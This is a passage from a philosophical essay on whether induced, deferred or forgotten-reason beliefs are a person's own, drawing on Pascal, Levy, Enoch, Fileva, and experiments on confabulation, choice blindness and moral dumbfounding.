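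Her technique is also not neutral. Meditation would presumably weaken indignation even in someone who had never heard an argument about free will, and some people think that indignation is part of our evidence that others deserve blame. If Diane ever wants to reopen the question, she may find that one side's case no longer moves her. This doesn't make her belief any less a result of her reasons, but it gives her cause to check now and then that she still holds it because of the argument.

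### Pascal's advice

In the *Pensées*, Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible gain is infinite. He then imagined a reader who accepts the argument but can't make himself believe. Pascal told him to act as if he believed, as earlier converts had done, by taking holy water and having masses said. This would lead him to believe. Pascal thought the reader's passions were the obstacle, and that the reader should try to weaken them instead of looking for more proofs.

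This is almost exactly Diane's method, but the reasons for using it differ. Diane wants to believe a conclusion because she thinks the evidence supports it, whereas the bet gives Pascal's reader a reason to *want* to believe in God without making it any more likely that God exists. Gertler describes a version of Diane whose reason is of the same sort as that of Pascal's reader. Most of her colleagues reject moral responsibility, and she adopts their view to improve her chances of tenure. Gertler's defence doesn't extend to her, because it relies on the original Diane's reasons all concerning moral responsibility.

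The Nora who knowingly took a drug to please her partner resembles Pascal's reader. She thought it would be good to believe that eating meat is wrong, and then arranged to believe it. But she would resemble Diane if she had read the arguments and accepted them, still felt at every family barbecue that there was nothing wrong with eating steak, and taken the drug so that her attitude would match her judgment. Her consent and the drug would be the same in both cases. So whether the belief is her own depends on whether she arranged the change because of what she thought about meat, not just on whether she arranged it herself.

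Gertler notices how easily a person could move from one case to the other. Someone who has to work on her own beliefs must ask herself what she is aiming at, and it may then occur to her to aim at happiness instead of the truth. Gertler rightly says that this temptation doesn't justify giving in to it. But the temptation explains why people may be suspicious of someone who is good at managing her own beliefs, even if she has only used the skill well so far.

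Pascal's reader might also become entitled to his belief later. If a religious life brings him experiences that he takes to be evidence of God, he could end up believing because of them, much as some of Bennett's Credamites later find evidence for beliefs they had willed. But the same experiences might have impressed him less if he hadn't been trying to believe.

### Levy on changing brains and changing surroundings

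So far the drug has mattered less than what Nora did with it. The philosopher Neil Levy generalizes this point in his *parity principle*, which says that the means used to change a mind, whether one's own or another person's, make no moral difference in themselves, and that we should ask only how the change affects the person. One version depends on the theory that minds extend beyond the skull, into the notebooks and devices that people think with. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy argues that if this theory is true, changing a brain can't be especially bad merely because it happens inside the head. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects this version and substantially revises a weaker one. *Neuroethics*, a review of Levy's book in Metapsychology, quotes the weaker version, which says that altering external props such as notebooks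 is on a par with altering brains "to the precise extent" that our reasons for worrying about one apply to the other.

Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions in the brain bypass a person's psychological capacities, so that she has less control over the results and they reflect her less. Levy (2016), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that influences which pass through a person's psychology can destroy her control just as much, and that direct interventions are sometimes harmless. He also thinks that indirect influences now threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones. His example is the ordinary and most respectable way of changing someone's mind, presenting evidence and argument. Levy (2010), in *Changing our minds*, points out that evidence can be false, and that someone may present it for the other person's own good. If Nora's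 friend had faked a report about slaughterhouses, he would have deceived her even though she weighed the evidence carefully.

I think Levy is right that the skull is the wrong place to draw the line, but the objection to induced beliefs doesn't draw it there. The objection is that a process such as drugging someone doesn't work through the person's grasp of considerations that bear on the truth. That is just as true of many indirect influences, such as the rhymes that made sayings seem more accurate. On the weaker version of the parity principle, a good reason to worry about the drug in Nora's coffee is equally a reason to worry about the rhymes, so the principle extends the objection to more cases without answering it.

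Parity does count against the objector in another way. If a person can make a belief from her upbringing her own by testing it, so can someone whose belief came from a drug or an electrode, provided the intervention left her able to test it.

Some philosophers think that drugs are objectionable even when they leave the person better off. Hoffman (2009), in *Antidepressants, Bioenhancements, and the Ethics of Self-Respect*, argues that people who take antidepressants can be treating themselves as objects. Hoffman adapts this idea from Martha Nussbaum and Rae Langton, who wrote about treating other people as objects. Hoffman thinks this is a reason against taking the drugs, but that taking them may still be right. Levy, whom Hoffman criticises at length, holds that in some cases there is nothing wrong with taking them.

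The disagreement seems easier to settle if we ask what the person could have done instead. Suppose someone is depressed and believes that her friends despise her. If she would give up this belief on hearing what they think of her, then taking a pill to remove it means adjusting a belief she could have settled by finding out. But if she has heard what they think, accepts that they are fond of her, and still can't shake the belief, she is in Diane's position. She treats one part of her mind as an object because it no longer responds to the rest, and she does so by acting on her own view of the evidence.

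Good judgment can even require a detached view of oneself. Gertler cites Victoria McGeer, who argues that people who aren't perfectly rational sometimes have to look at themselves from outside to find the biases that affect how their reasons strike them. Gertler also cites Levy's point about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members introduce themselves as alcoholics. When an addict is deciding whether to drink, his reasons for drinking can seem stronger than his reasons for stopping, so he may do better to remember what kind of drinker he is than to weigh the question afresh. It would be perverse to accuse him of lacking self-respect. The charge fits much better with the version of Nora who took the drug to please her partner, because she had no such difficulty to overcome.

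## Believing without being able to say why

An alcoholic who distrusts his reasons for drinking knows something about where they come from. People usually know much less about the sources of their beliefs. Someone who thinks that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or that a colleague is unreliable, may only be able to say that she has thought so for years. On Goldberg's definition, an autonomous thinker could explain, if asked, how her reasons bear on what she believes, so this person is not autonomous in either belief. To see whether she has lost anything, it helps to consider people who have forgotten their reasons, people who could never put them into words, and people who took someone else's word.

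### Forgotten reasons

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people don't keep track of why they believe things, and that it would be foolish to try, because the records would clutter their minds. Someone who gave up every belief whose grounds she had forgotten would lose most of what she knows. Harman proposed a weaker rule, that a person should drop a belief when she comes to think her reasons for it were bad. Forgetting the reasons doesn't by itself suggest that they were bad.

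In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Alvin Goldman gives the example of Sally, who read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. She still believes it but no longer remembers where she read it. Goldman thinks she still knows it. If she had read it in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid she had no good reason to trust, and had then forgotten this, she would not know it, even though her belief would seem the same to her. The reasons she can give today therefore don't determine whether she knows it.

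Suppose Nora was persuaded of a belief by an argument she has since forgotten. Now suppose instead that she holds the belief because someone drugged her coffee. She can say equally little for it in either case, but only in the first did reasons persuade her.

Forgetting your reasons does make it harder to answer new objections. *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (Levy, 2023) reports Jonathan Matheson's point that someone who has worked through a question can deal with new objections better than someone who took a reliable person's word for the answer. The second person can't tell whether her informant had already considered the objection. Nora, who has forgotten her reasons, is in the same position with respect to her past self. Suppose she reads that ploughing fields kills so many small animals that a vegetarian diet is no kinder than a diet of grass-fed beef. She doesn't know whether the argument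 that persuaded her had an answer to this, so she can only lower her confidence a little or start again. The belief is still hers, though she is now less able to repair it when it is challenged.

### Judgments that outrun explanation

In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. He began to feel uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant couldn't say what had alarmed him, and credited extrasensory perception. Klein's questioning revealed that the room had been too hot, and the fire too quiet, for a kitchen fire.

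If Klein's reconstruction is right, the lieutenant's unease was a response to heat and quiet. These bear on whether a house is safe, so he was responding to reasons, although he couldn't cite them. Carter's Truetemp also has accurate thoughts he can't account for, but they come from a device a surgeon implanted, while the lieutenant had learned from years of fighting fires.

So someone who can't explain a judgment may still have a very good grasp of the reasons for it. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had disagreed for years about how far to trust experts, gave a joint account of when to trust such judgments in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). An expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for someone to learn its patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is reliable.

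Moral judgments rarely come with feedback of this kind, since people don't find out the next day that they were wrong about euthanasia. People rely on moral intuitions anyway. Fileva (2022) notes in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that philosophers have found it very hard to explain why people judge different versions of the trolley problem differently. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man into its path to save the five. Few philosophers conclude that we should ignore these judgments until someone explains them, although Peter Singer and Joshua Greene are prominent exceptions.

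The drugged Nora's new conviction would seem to her exactly like a moral intuition, so she would appear to have as much right to it as others have to their verdicts on trolley problems. Nothing she has learned about animals led her to the conviction, but she can't detect this by examining how it feels. Asking whether she can defend it wouldn't help either, since people also hold on to moral verdicts after running out of reasons for them, as in the experiments on "moral dumbfounding".

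### Taking a friend's word about right and wrong

Alison Hills began a 2009 article with a case very close to one of Nora's histories. Eleanor enjoys meat but has come to realise that eating it raises moral questions. Rather than think about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her because the friend is generally reliable. Unlike Sally, Eleanor can name her source, but she can't say anything else in favour of her belief.

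Philosophers who think Eleanor has gone wrong are called pessimists about moral deference, and their opponents are called optimists. Both sides would allow her to take the friend's word about the weather, and to rely on the friend for facts about slaughterhouses and draw the moral conclusion herself. They disagree about what Fileva calls *pure* deference, in which the friend has no more facts than Eleanor but is better at judging right and wrong.

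Hills objects that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Eleanor may even know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't grasp why. Someone who understood could explain the wrongness in her own words and reach the right answer about a similar case. Eleanor would have to phone her friend again to find out about eggs, leather or an animal killed on the road. Fileva replies that people who trust their own intuitions about trolleys also lack understanding, and nobody objects to that, so a lack of understanding can't be what is wrong with deference. This is a good reply to the claim that Eleanor did something improper, but she still lacks something she needs if she can't work out whether eating eggs is wrong.

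Robert Howell, who is concerned with virtue, imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question typed into it. Its users could learn whether to eat each steak without becoming wiser or better people. Fileva accepts that an ideally wise person wouldn't form beliefs this way, but adds that such a person wouldn't rely on unexplained gut feelings either, which people generally accept.

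Julia Driver raises a concern about autonomy, which is the one closest to the objection against induced beliefs. In reply, Fileva draws on a distinction between *direct* autonomy, which a person exercises by working out the answer, and *indirect* autonomy, which she exercises by choosing whom to trust. Eleanor has indirect autonomy. Lacking direct autonomy can't be a special problem for moral beliefs, because people who trust a physicist lack it too. Fileva adds that people who rely on their own intuitions also lack direct autonomy, because they are in effect deferring to those intuitions.

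This last comparison seems wrong for people like the fire lieutenant. When he trusted his unease, he was using an ability he had spent years acquiring, not taking a witness's word. The comparison fits the drugged Nora much better. When she trusts her conviction, she is in effect taking the word of whoever chose the drug, without knowing that anyone has told her anything. Eleanor at least knows that she is relying on a friend, and can ask herself whether the friend deserves her trust. This makes Eleanor much more autonomous than Nora, though neither can say what is wrong with eating meat.

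Optimists say that deference is often right. Enoch argued in 2014 that when the stakes are high, as when someone must decide whether a war is just, getting the answer right can matter more than working it out alone. Paulina Sliwa argues that many of the pessimists' examples are troubling because of the ignorance they reveal. If someone needs a friend to tell him that burning cats for fun is wrong, something was already the matter with him. *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* (Jones 2025) gives a better example for the optimists. Jimmy, who sits on a hiring committee, fails to notice when applicants are being sexist, but his female colleagues do notice, and he accepts their judgment. Most people would think worse of him if he insisted on relying on his own.

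Jones also observes that children have produced serious mathematics but none has written a great work of ethics, and he takes this as evidence that people can become morally wise only by being taught. He suggests that testimony might be the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs, though he claims only that the idea deserves serious discussion. The lack of moral prodigies is weak evidence for this idea, because children have also had little experience of grief, illness or responsibility for others, and moral wisdom may need experience more than instruction.

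Fileva thinks something is wrong with routine moral deference, but traces the problem to social expectations rather than to the individual. People expect the best results in physics from leaving the work to specialists, but in morality, at least in Western societies, they expect everyone to help steer the community. On this view, Williams and Bates, two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V*, fail to do their share when they obey the king but decline to ask whether his war is just. So there is a presumption against moral deference, though a good enough reason can outweigh it.

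If Fileva is right, the Nora who relies on her friend lets other people down by not contributing a judgment of her own, but she doesn't fail to govern herself. It would be different if she deferred about everything. Fileva quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgment for decades and came to regret it: "I can't even say I made my own mistakes". Stevens lost autonomy over much of his life, and asking one friend one question does nothing so serious. The effect of deference on autonomy depends a great deal on whom a person trusts, how much and why. This fits the argument in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy* (Lillehammer 2014) that moral deference poses no single distinctive puzzle.

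### Whether Eleanor is being true to herself

Andreas Mogensen suggested that deference bothers people because the person who defers seems inauthentic. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick, 2024) tested this on 451 people in the United States with two versions of Eleanor's story. In one, she takes her friend's word and becomes a vegetarian. In the other, she listens to her friend, thinks the matter through and reaches the same conclusion. On five-point scales, participants rated their feelings about her at 2.86 when she deferred and 3.60 when she thought for herself. They rated their agreement that she was being true to herself at 2.50 when she deferred and 3.82 when she didn't.

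A second experiment, with about 900 people and seven-point scales, added two versions in which Eleanor learns from her friend that meat cooks best in a searing pan.

| Eleanor's question | What she does | How people felt about her | Being true to herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is eating meat wrong? | thinks it through | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Is eating meat wrong? | takes her friend's word | 4.11 | 3.59 |
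| How should she cook meat? | looks into it | 4.94 | 5.60 |
| How should she cook meat? | takes her friend's word | 4.94 | 4.85 |

People thought no worse of Eleanor for trusting her friend about pans, although they saw her as slightly less true to herself. They did think worse of her for trusting her friend on the moral question, and in a statistical analysis, seeing her as inauthentic accounted for part of the difference.

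The results suggest that people care about this, but it is unclear why. In the story of the moral deferrer, she asks her friend "rather than thinking further". The story about the pan contains no such remark, so participants may have been reacting to a description of someone who avoids thinking. Participants' own opinions about meat also affected how authentic they found her, though Brick's analysis allowed for this. The experiments varied only what Eleanor did, so the link between authenticity and approval is a correlation. People who disliked her for some other reason may also have rated her as less authentic.

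Brick doesn't think the results settle the philosophical dispute. If participants see Eleanor as a poser who passes off her friend's view as her own, their complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to someone who openly says "my friend convinced me". Mogensen doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives scrutiny, so he thinks his explanation helps the optimists.

### Choosing a partner and forming a belief

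It makes sense to make some decisions oneself even if somebody else would make them better. In a 2023 draft, *Why Isn't (Purely) Epistemic Autonomy of Value?*, Enoch gives the example of choosing a romantic partner. A person might accept that his mother would choose better and still reasonably insist on choosing for himself. He wants a good partner, but he also wants the choice to be his, even if he ends up with a somewhat worse partner.

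Enoch then asks whether anyone could reasonably do the same with a belief. Suppose he has checked a proof and thinks a certain formula is a theorem, but a colleague he admits is much better at mathematics says it isn't. If he sticks to his view because he values thinking for himself, he has to believe both that the formula is a theorem and that it probably isn't. He is like someone who prefers to judge a liquid's temperature with his finger while admitting that the thermometer is more accurate. The son who turns down his mother's choice isn't incoherent in this way, since he can think her candidate the better partner and still prefer one he has chosen himself.

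Enoch considers several explanations for why belief and choice should differ and finds none fully satisfactory. The most helpful is that a potential partner can be good in many ways that don't fit on one scale, which leaves room for a person's own preferences, while a belief has much less to recommend it apart from being true. Another explanation, transparency, is that whether a conclusion would be a person's own has no bearing on whether it is true.

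This also answers a question raised by Enoch's notion of sovereignty: what it could mean to have the final say over a belief. Enoch says that someone who takes a colleague's word still has the final say, just as he does when he reads a thermometer. Eleanor therefore keeps her sovereignty. Non-alienation gives no better reason for refusing help. Enoch imagines a philosopher, Bas, who is deeply committed to rejecting a common form of inference. Bas can't reasonably dismiss the word of Gil, whom he accepts as more reliable, just because Gil uses that inference.

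If Enoch is right, the fact that a belief didn't come from one's own thinking is no reason to give it up. That weakens one version of the objection to induced beliefs. If Nora had excellent evidence that her drug produced only true beliefs, it would be perverse of her to reject the belief because it wasn't her own work. Her complaint has to be that the drug would have convinced her whatever the truth about meat. Enoch allows that someone's autonomy may still give *other people* a reason not to interfere with what she believes, so his argument doesn't excuse whoever drugged the coffee.

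The mathematical example is clearer than moral ones because it is easy to recognise a better mathematician. Eleanor may have little evidence that her friend judges moral questions better than she does. But this is a doubt about the friend's reliability, and Enoch's argument applies only once Eleanor accepts that her friend is reliable. He also thinks that moral decisions are more like beliefs than like the choice of a partner, since it seems wrong to accept a worse moral decision just to make it oneself.

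Enoch concedes that a life in which someone never thought for herself would be poorer, even if relying on others made sense every time. He explains this with Jon Elster's idea of states that are *essentially by-products*, such as sleep and spontaneity, which people tend not to achieve by aiming at them directly. Someone who tries to be autonomous for its own sake seems slightly ridiculous. People become autonomous by caring about other things, such as whether eating meat is wrong, and going about them in their own way. Enoch isn't certain that autonomy in belief has this kind of value, but he thinks that if it does, this would explain how thinking for oneself could be good without being evidence for anything.

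### Self-government with other people's help

The ideal of the thinker who relies on nobody is old. *Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* recalls that Descartes told inquirers not to rely on other people's ideas, and that Locke denied that others' opinions give us knowledge even when they are true. Levy thinks philosophers who praise "intellectual autonomy" keep this ideal alive even when they reject it. They say the autonomous thinker relies on others to the right extent, and Levy compares them to people on an imaginary planet who praise a virtue called "shouting down", which they explain consists mostly of listening respectfully. A misleading name can do harm when people who say "do your own research" draw on the prestige of independence. Levy observes that critics usually accuse them of hypocrisy without questioning the ideal. He would replace "intellectual autonomy" with *intellectual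 interdependence*, a term he takes from Heather Battaly, who thinks people need both virtues.

Carter and Levy's *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, published in October 2026, goes further. They argue that the only autonomy in thinking worth having *requires* dependence on other people, tools and technology. They think people manage their beliefs and attention through collaborators and institutions they trust, and could not do it nearly so well alone. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy*, which describes the research project that led to the book, recognises a difficulty that the pessimists would press, which is that deferring to an expert about whether vaccines are safe seems much less troubling than deferring to one about whether individual welfare should give way to the community's.

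Even if autonomy depends on outside influences, a drug influences Nora differently from a friend she relies on. She can ask her friend questions, compare his answer with other people's and stop trusting him if he turns out to be careless, but she can do none of this with the drug. Dependence supports self-government when the person can find out whether what she depends on is any good, or when others have checked it for her, as engineers check a thermometer.

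### Finding out about the drug

Suppose someone tells Nora what was in her coffee. She has learned nothing about animals, so she has no new evidence that eating meat is acceptable. Epistemologists would call her discovery an *undercutting defeater*, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. In John Pollock's standard example, a wall looks red, then the viewer learns that red lights are shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer good evidence that it is.

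In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce imagined a case like Nora's. One pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo and another makes them believe that he lost. Someone who has always believed that Napoleon lost discovers that his belief came from the second pill. Joyce thinks he should stop relying on the belief until he finds proper evidence, even though it is true.

Suppose Nora's drug convinces nine people in ten, whether or not eating meat is wrong. Her being convinced is then equally likely either way, so it is no evidence about whether eating meat is wrong. Once she knows this, she should be only as confident as the rest of her evidence warrants. The Nora who took the drug knowingly has known this all along, so she has good reason to distrust her new belief from the first morning.

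But people can say something similar about many ordinary convictions. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, tended to accept a distinction between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths that depend on the world, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. He suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. Adam Elga's *Lucky to Be Rational* (2008) takes up the related worry that people owe even their good standards of reasoning to luck. If the drug undercuts Nora's new belief, her childhood on a cattle farm might also undercut her old one.

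Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that such a discovery has any special force. He thinks that when it should shake someone's confidence, it does so by revealing a more familiar problem, for instance that she lacks the evidence she thought she had, or that equally capable people disagree with her. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) gives a more precise rule. A person should lose confidence to the extent that the discovery gives her a good reason to think she is mistaken that doesn't rely on the disputed belief. The person doesn't have to prove from scratch that she is reliable, which nobody could do even for eyesight.

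The drug clearly gives Nora the kind of reason for doubt Vavova has in mind, because it is no more reliable than a guess as a way of forming an opinion. Her upbringing gives her a weaker reason, since her parents knew a good deal about cattle but also made their living by selling them. So when Nora hears about the coffee, she shouldn't just go back to thinking that there is nothing wrong with steak. She has reason to reconsider both opinions.

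Vavova points out that someone who set aside all her moral beliefs at once would have no way to tell whether any of them was mistaken. Nora needs to set aside only her views about meat and whatever else the drug changed, so she can still compare farming with things she is sure are wrong, such as tormenting a dog. If she doesn't know how much the drug changed, she can ask people who didn't drink the coffee. In that case she needs others in order to govern her own mind, much as Carter and Levy say.

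Suppose she does all this and concludes that eating meat is wrong after all. As with Truetemp when he examined his belief and kept it, the belief is hers only if the new reasons now sustain it. If she learned that cattle suffer much less than she had read and her conviction stayed just as strong, her belief would still depend on the coffee rather than on those reasons. She would have less cause to fear that the drug had biased her second look if the drug had worn off beforehand, or if the same arguments persuaded people who had never taken it.

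Enoch's remark about by-products applies to how Nora looks for reasons. If she looks for them in order to make the belief her own, she already knows which conclusion she wants and will probably stop when she has enough to support it. She has a better chance of making up her own mind if she stops thinking about whose belief it is and tries to find out whether eating meat is wrong.

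## Experiments on how well people know why they believe

A person who has forgotten her reasons for a belief usually knows that she has forgotten them. But people sometimes readily and sincerely give a false account of why they believe or chose something, which psychologists call *confabulation*. This matters for Goldberg's standard, on which an autonomous thinker could explain how her reasons bear on her belief, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with how she came by the belief or why she still holds it.

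### Stockings in a row

In one of several small experiments reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them when the interviewer suggested it.

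In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. People also credited influences that had no effect. In one test, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had added to the effect.

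Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by applying a general theory about what usually causes such responses, not by observing what went on in their minds. On this view, their explanations are right when the theory happens to fit.

In one of the older experiments they reviewed, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own views. Those who thought they had freely chosen to write came to agree more with their essays, but when the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. Unlike Nora, who remembers enjoying steak the day before, these participants didn't know that their opinions had changed.

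The shop and classroom studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson admitted. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And someone can be right that she chose a detergent because her mother used it, even if the word "ocean" helped bring that brand to mind. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds the philosophical objection that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings and coming to prefer one without knowing that its position had made the difference.

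### When people do know what they weighed

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge in five studies with 1,144 people. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with the weights that person had reported. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

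Other participants saw the same choices and earned a bonus for guessing the weights accurately. They did worse than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which suggests that the choosers were not merely drawing conclusions from their own behaviour. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

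The conditions favoured accuracy. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these people, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. The more important difference from the stockings study is that participants were given the attributes as things to consider. Both sets of results make sense if people know fairly well which of the considerations they weighed counted most, but are poor at noticing influences they never considered, such as the drug in Nora's coffee.

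### The wrong photograph

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group was mistaken, but usually not that any particular person was. We can't tell from the stocking experiment which shoppers would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it.

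People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent on the most generous count. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph now in front of them was not smiling. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Hall et al. (2010) did much the same with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

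In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the trick from tastes in faces and jam to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. One was that governments should not be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come away and uncovered the opposite statement, so that someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now seemed to have strongly supported it. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed.

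Participants corrected about half of the reversals, mostly because they thought they had misread the question, but 69 per cent accepted at least one. Three independent raters, who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but participants still missed almost a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. Participants who described their moral convictions as strong noticed reversals no more often than anyone else.

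This result goes further than the stockings experiment, because these people seem to have lost track of what they thought as well as why. Someone who checked the answer on the form by thinking about surveillance (transparency) should have found that she disagreed with it. Many participants apparently took the form as evidence of their own views and then looked for reasons to support it.

### People who notice and say nothing

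The results would mean much less if participants had noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this in two experiments with 64 people. In the first, 41 people chose between photographs, and in 8 of 30 rounds the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected. They objected to 56 per cent of these swaps at the time, and picked out 84 per cent after the researchers told them about the trick. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils widened when they saw a swapped photograph, as pupils do in surprise, whether or not they said anything.

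The second experiment used faces, as the original study had, and its results were more mixed. Participants objected to 60 per cent of the swaps, but they could later identify only 29 per cent of those they had let pass. Their pupils widened here too, so they had registered the change at some level, though this doesn't settle whether they were aware of it. The swaps were also frequent enough to arouse suspicion, and Grassi and colleagues didn't test moral or political opinions.

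Trust in the experimenter also affects the results. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found in three experiments that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. If the experimenter seems competent and the computer seems to work, a participant can reasonably infer that she pressed the wrong key. If she then makes up a reason for the choice just to be helpful, she isn't confabulating, because she isn't offering it sincerely.

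### Whether a reversed opinion lasts

If someone still gives an opinion a week later on a new questionnaire, politeness is a poor explanation for it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, that looked for such opinions. Participants rated their agreement with 12 proposals about health care, schools and the environment on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, after the computer had moved two of the four to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the other half also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

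As before, people accepted about half of the reversals. The table gives the share of ratings that had crossed the midpoint since the first questionnaire, listing the first experiment and then the second.

| What happened to the answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, and the person accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Reversed, and the person corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
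| Left alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The first row overstates the effect of the trick, because participants had been less confident in the answers whose reversal they accepted, and some of those opinions might have drifted anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the reversed answers, even the ones participants corrected, because the computer chose at random which answers to reverse. By this measure, opinions moved 12 or 13 points towards the false answer within minutes. After a week, 5 points of the shift remained in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The remaining shift is modest, but participants had been given no new arguments or facts about schools or health care.

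Strandberg and colleagues also found that, among people who accepted a reversal, those who had to explain the answer moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it. They conclude that people persuaded themselves. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the reversals, so the ones they still accepted may have concerned their weakest opinions. Across all reversed answers, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. The time people spent arguing for a reversed answer they had accepted also made no difference to how far they moved.

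Results from elections differ. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the paper trick during a Swedish general election to try to shift people's opinions and how they intended to vote. Participants detected at most 22 per cent of the altered answers. In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident of the reversed answers, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal.

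An opinion that someone acquires in this way is induced, at least at first, because a mark on a form has no bearing on whether schools need reform. But a person who then defends the opinion thinks about schools, and she may come up with good reasons for it. If she still holds the opinion a week later because of those reasons, it is no longer purely induced.

### Judging without a reason

Experiments on *moral dumbfounding* study people who, unlike the survey participants, run out of reasons for their judgements. Around 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about several strange cases. In the most famous, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt reports that only 20 per cent of the students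 thought this was all right. The others offered one reason after another, such as the danger of birth defects, and gave each one up when the interviewer reminded them of the details, but they rarely changed their verdict.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that these people did have reasons. Some doubt that the siblings could escape harm, even though the story says they did. Others think that sex between siblings is wrong because it violates a norm. The first point is a good one. An interviewer can stipulate that nothing went wrong, but Julie and Mark couldn't have known this beforehand, and taking a serious risk can be wrong even if no harm results.

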